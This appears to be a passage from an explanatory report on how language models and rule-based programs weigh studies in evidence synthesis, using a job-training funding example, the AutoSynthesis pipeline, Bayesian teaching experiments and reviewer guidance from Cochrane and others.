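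In the funding decision, if the official and the chatbot both give the pilot a third of the weight, each arrives at 8.7 points, and their agreement makes the official more confident in a wrong estimate. If the chatbot instead ignores the pilot, it gets 3.0, which is close to correct. Averaging 3.0 with the official's 8.7 gives 5.8, still enough to fund the programme. The gap of almost 6 points is more useful than the average because it gives the official a reason to ask how each weighted the studies.

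It is unclear which of these is more common. People tend to give too much weight to striking results from small samples. Many of the older or smaller models in Xie and Alanwar's ruler experiment also responded too little to precision, which would compound that error, while Mai and colleagues' models leaned towards the larger group, which would partly cancel it. The newest models nearly always weighted simple evidence correctly when the prompt included all the figures, and an official who overruled one of them on a hunch would make the decision worse.

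Even when a person and a model have different weaknesses, they can lose the advantage of working together if one sees the other's answer before forming a judgement. In an analysis of 58 cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the model's answer included all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues therefore want physicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's. An official could likewise write down which study deserves most weight before asking the chatbot, and not tell the chatbot what they wrote.

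Checking whether this works takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. In their example, an independent pair would produce about 7 shared errors in 1,000 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 14, far too wide to rule out an excess of 20%. Such a pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A ministry that made 40 funding decisions a year would need 500 years to collect 20,000 cases.

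## Calculating the weights instead of judging them

The ministry could use a statistical program to calculate how much each study should count, instead of relying on a chatbot's judgment. The model could find the studies and copy out each estimate and standard error, the program could compute the weights and the pooled estimate, and the model could then explain the result. A formula gives the same weights every time, regardless of the order of the studies or how memorable their titles are.

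Work on other problems supports dividing the task this way. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) has a language model list the factors that bear on a question, then computes the answer with a Bayesian network, which combines probabilities by fixed rules. The network's probabilities were 30% better than those the model gave directly. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) has a language model turn an informal description of a problem into many formal statistical models, which software fits to the data and averages. In Li and colleagues' coin experiments, models did much better once they had written the counts down, which is a small version of the same idea.

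For evidence synthesis, the plan works only if the model copies the numbers correctly, the studies report comparable numbers, somebody makes the choices that the formula leaves open, and the explanation preserves what matters in the calculation. AutoSynthesis, the system that Taherinezhad and colleagues built, shows how hard each condition is to meet.

### How AutoSynthesis works

Taherinezhad and colleagues used language models for the reading and ordinary code for the arithmetic. A planning agent turns the question into a protocol with criteria for including studies and a definition of a positive effect. A search agent queries five sources, including PubMed and arXiv, and removes duplicates by comparing titles. Other agents fetch the full papers, decide which qualify and list the separate experiments in each.

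An extraction agent then maps each paper's hypotheses and outcomes before copying any statistics. A validation agent checks each copied number against the paper, corrects it if it is wrong and removes it if it has no match. Fixed code converts the results to a common scale, estimates τ, and computes the weights and the pooled estimate. It also repeats the calculation with each result left out in turn. A model then writes the report. A full run with GPT-5.4 mini took about half an hour and cost about $1.50, whereas a systematic review by people often takes more than a thousand hours.

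### How well it agreed with experts

On whether language models persuade better than people, the system estimated 0.143 (95% interval 0.059 to 0.226) and the experts estimated 0.020 (95% interval −0.048 to 0.093). A reader would conclude from the system's result that the models persuade better, but from the experts' result that nobody has shown a difference. The tolerance of 0.20 would count any estimate from −0.18 to 0.22 as agreement with the experts, so passing that test is weak evidence that the system reached the right conclusion. Taherinezhad and colleagues mention several reference cases but give detailed results only for this one.

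The system found 28 papers and classified 19 as eligible, but could use only 8 in the calculation, because the other 11 lacked the necessary statistics or it could not extract them. Human reviewers have the same problem, although they can ask a study's investigators for missing figures. If papers with complete statistics tend to report larger effects, the pooled estimate will be too high, and changing the weights of the included papers cannot correct it.

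Taherinezhad and colleagues could match seven of the system's effects with the experts' figures for the same results. The correlation was 0.69, so one set accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Seven pairs are too few to say much about accuracy in general. The published comparison also leaves out the standard errors, which determine the weights.

The system seems to have counted one set of experiments twice. Its list of included studies has two entries by Bai with slightly different titles, one beginning "LLM-generated" and the other "AI-Generated". Both contain three experiments on the same policies with the same models, so they are probably an article and an earlier version of it. Comparing titles would miss this duplication. Six more of the 20 effects come from two experiments on vaccine messages, each with three outcomes, but a standard random-effects calculation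 treats all 20 effects as independent.

Counting errors matter a lot because the results varied so much. The system estimated that 88% of the variation between effects was not due to chance. With that much heterogeneity, a study with four times the typical sample gets only about 10% more weight, while entering a study twice roughly doubles its weight. Even if the program applied the formula correctly, the answer depended more on what the agents counted as a separate result than on how precise each result was.

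### One misread standard error

A single wrong digit can do even more damage. Suppose the extraction agent reads the job-training pilot's standard error as 1 instead of 10. The pilot's precision rises from 0.01 to 1, and the pooled estimate becomes

(1 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 2) / 1.5 = 14.3

instead of 3.3. The 95% interval runs from 12.7 to 15.9, so the official would be confident that the programme far exceeds the ministry's 5-point threshold. A chatbot that simply averaged the three effects would have said 8.7. Precise calculation with a wrong input is therefore worse here than no weighting at all.

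Estimating τ from the data reduces the error but does not remove it. The pilot's misread standard error makes the programme appear to work much better in some places than others, so DerSimonian and Laird's method gives a τ of about 11 and almost equal weights. The pooled estimate is then 8.8, with an interval from −4.1 to 21.6. The same method gave 3.7 with the correct standard error.

Searching the paper for the number may not catch such an error, since a "1" probably appears somewhere. In AutoSynthesis, the validation agent marks a result as invented only if the test statistic, P value or means are missing from the paper, so a wrong standard error alone wouldn't be flagged. Comparing the standard error with the sample size is a better check. With 50 people in each group and a 20-point difference between them, the standard error can't be below about 5.7 points, whatever the employment rates.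 Ordinary code can apply this check to every study, without the side effects that prompts to check statistics had in Pradhan and Goley's experiment.

### Choices the formula leaves open

Even if the numbers were correct, somebody would still have to decide whether to allow for differences between places, whether to include a large but biased study in the calculation, and whether two papers describe the same trainees.

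AutoSynthesis always allows for differences between settings by including τ. That is a reasonable default, but it gives small studies relatively more weight, and the system's own test found signs that their results were distorted (P = 0.006). It also rates each study's risk of bias and includes the ratings in the report, but the weights depend only on the standard errors and τ. Choosing such rules still takes judgement, but fixing them in code lets a critic see them and rerun the analysis with different ones.

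The written explanation can also leave out information. For its short interpretation, AutoSynthesis gives the model the pooled estimate, its interval and P value, two measures of heterogeneity and the number of effects. The model does not receive the individual weights, so readers could not learn from the interpretation that one study dominates the pooled estimate. Supplying the figures may not be enough either, since sample sizes were explained badly in the reports from Komarla's court system even though all of them were available.

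### Training models to weigh evidence

Much of the evidence that officials read cannot be put into a table of estimates and standard errors, so researchers have tried to improve the model's own judgement. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with a game about booking flights. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated customer and then learns which one the customer wanted. It has to infer from these choices how much the customer cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time.

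A program that calculates the probabilities exactly starts with 624 possible sets of customer preferences, all equally likely, and updates them by Bayes' rule after each choice. It picked the customer's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Three small open models still picked it only 37% or 38% of the time after five rounds, barely better than guessing.

Qiu and colleagues then trained one version of these models to copy the customers' true choices and another to copy the exact program's recommendations, including its many early mistakes. They trained the models only on flights but also tested them on hotels and on real products from a shopping site. The table shows the models' accuracy after the final round.

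| Model | Trained to copy | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Nothing | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | True choices | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | The exact program | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | Nothing | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | True choices | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | The exact program | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Nothing | 37% | 36% | 43% |
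| Qwen 2.5 7B | True choices | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | The exact program | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Training a model to copy a program's educated guesses, which Qiu and colleagues call Bayesian teaching, worked better than training it to copy the right answers. In the first round, nobody could infer the right answer from the evidence, so a model that learns to give it anyway may learn to be certain too soon. The program's guesses show what a reasoner should conclude from the evidence so far.

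One result comes close to precision weighting. Some choices reveal more about a customer's preferences than others. For example, choosing between two flights that differ only in price gives direct evidence of the customer's preference on price. The original Gemma model ignored how informative a choice was. Both trained versions took it into account, and the one trained on the program's guesses did so considerably more.

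The skill transferred to hotel and shopping tasks, but these also involve inferring someone's preferences from their choices. Nobody has tested whether this training helps a model pool studies with different standard errors. The models were also small and are now old, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models or models trained to reason would benefit.

When 500 real people played the customers, the trained models did better than the exact program, because the program assumed that people's choices would match the preferences they had stated, and sometimes they didn't. But asking a model to rate the customer's preferences and then computing the recommendation from those ratings generally worked better than asking it for a recommendation directly, so training and calculation can be combined.

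*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the same trained models, mainly Gemma. The version trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. Reordering the evidence made no significant difference to either.

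Tsvilodub and colleagues then estimated each model's beliefs about the customer from its internal activity and had the exact program choose a flight based on those beliefs. Agreement rose from 84% to 86% in the first version and from 69% to 78% in the second. The second version therefore held useful information that it didn't fully use, and the exact program recovered some of it. In the first version, the remaining errors came mostly from the beliefs, so better arithmetic can't fix them. They used only the flight game in these tests and leave other tasks to future work.

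### Learning weights from past forecasts

Forecasts seldom come with a standard error, but a forecaster's past errors can take its place. If two unbiased forecasts have typical errors s₁ and s₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the best weight for the first is

a = (s₂² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

When the two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), this is ordinary precision weighting, and a forecaster whose errors are half as large as the other's gets 80% of the weight. If ρ is 0.5, that forecaster should get all of it, because the other adds no new information. Weights learned from a long enough record can therefore account for correlated errors as well as precision, without an instruction to count each source once.

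Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, learned such weights for 70 language models' forecasts of real events. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions, then combined pairs of models that were each weaker than the best in their group. They fitted the weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half. With learned weights, 28.1% of the 1,121 pairs matched or beat the best single model, compared with 6.2% for a plain average. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model brought little further improvement.

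The learned weights didn't have to sum to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. Peng and colleagues report that correcting individual models in this way doesn't generally explain the gains. A bigger problem is that they used the test scores to decide which model was best and which pairs counted as weaker, so the results show that good pairs existed but not that anyone could have picked them in advance. Some questions also came in related parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or in only one. The main experiment split these parts at random, so closely related ones could appear in both halves.

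Each group had more than 1,000 questions with known answers. An official with three studies of a training programme has no known answers, because nobody learns the true effect afterwards. The weights then have to come from the studies' standard errors.

### Guidance for reviewers

Organisations that publish evidence reviews allow AI but hold the reviewers responsible for the result. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Reviewers may use AI, with human oversight, if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour. They must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including when it extracts numbers, combines data from two or more studies or rates the certainty of evidence.

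The statement supports RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a more detailed set of recommendations. Its developers presented an updated version in April 2026, according to the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026). Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* summarises that version and reports that language models are "not acceptable for use" in combining results across studies numerically, but rule-based programs are acceptable. Reviewers may let a model write the analysis code if they document it and know enough to check it. They should also check the numbers that a model extracts.

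Nested Knowledge sells a rule-based program of this kind and stresses that its summary of the rule is its own interpretation. Still, the rule as Nested Knowledge describes it matches the division of work in AutoSynthesis, with people checking the extraction. The rule applies to formal reviews, so it doesn't protect an official who pastes three studies into a chatbot.

### Checks on the weights

The joint statement's reporting list mostly covers details of the AI tool, such as its name, version, purpose and known limitations. It also includes sharing data and code where practical. To check the weighting, a reader needs a table of each study's estimate, standard error and weight, and the pooled estimate without that study. The table below gives these figures for the job-training studies with the misread standard error.

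| Study | Effect | Standard error used | Weight | Estimate without this study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 | 1 | 67% | 3.0 |
| North | 4 | 2 | 17% | 16.4 |
| South | 2 | 2 | 17% | 16.8 |

An official who knows that the pilot had about 100 participants and the other trials about 2,500 each can see that the weights are wrong. The last column shows that the decision depends entirely on the pilot, because the estimate falls from 14.3 to 3.0 without it. With the correct standard error, leaving out any one study gives an estimate between 2.7 and 4.6, below the 5-point threshold.

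Leaving out one study at a time can miss an error that appears in the table twice. If the table listed the misread pilot as both a preprint and an article, the pooled estimate would be 16.6, and removing either copy would still leave it at 14.3. AutoSynthesis's own check is therefore less reassuring. Its estimate stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16, but the check removed only one effect at a time, which left the other copy of each duplicated experiment in place. Removing all results from the same group of participants together would be a better test.

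The check also misses a study that gets too little weight. If the agent read the northern trial's standard error as 20 instead of 2, the pooled estimate would be 2.7 with or without that trial. A reader could catch the mistake only by seeing in the weights that a trial of 2,500 people got 1%. The statistical program should therefore print the whole table directly into the summary, so that the model can explain the figures but cannot drop or miscopy them.
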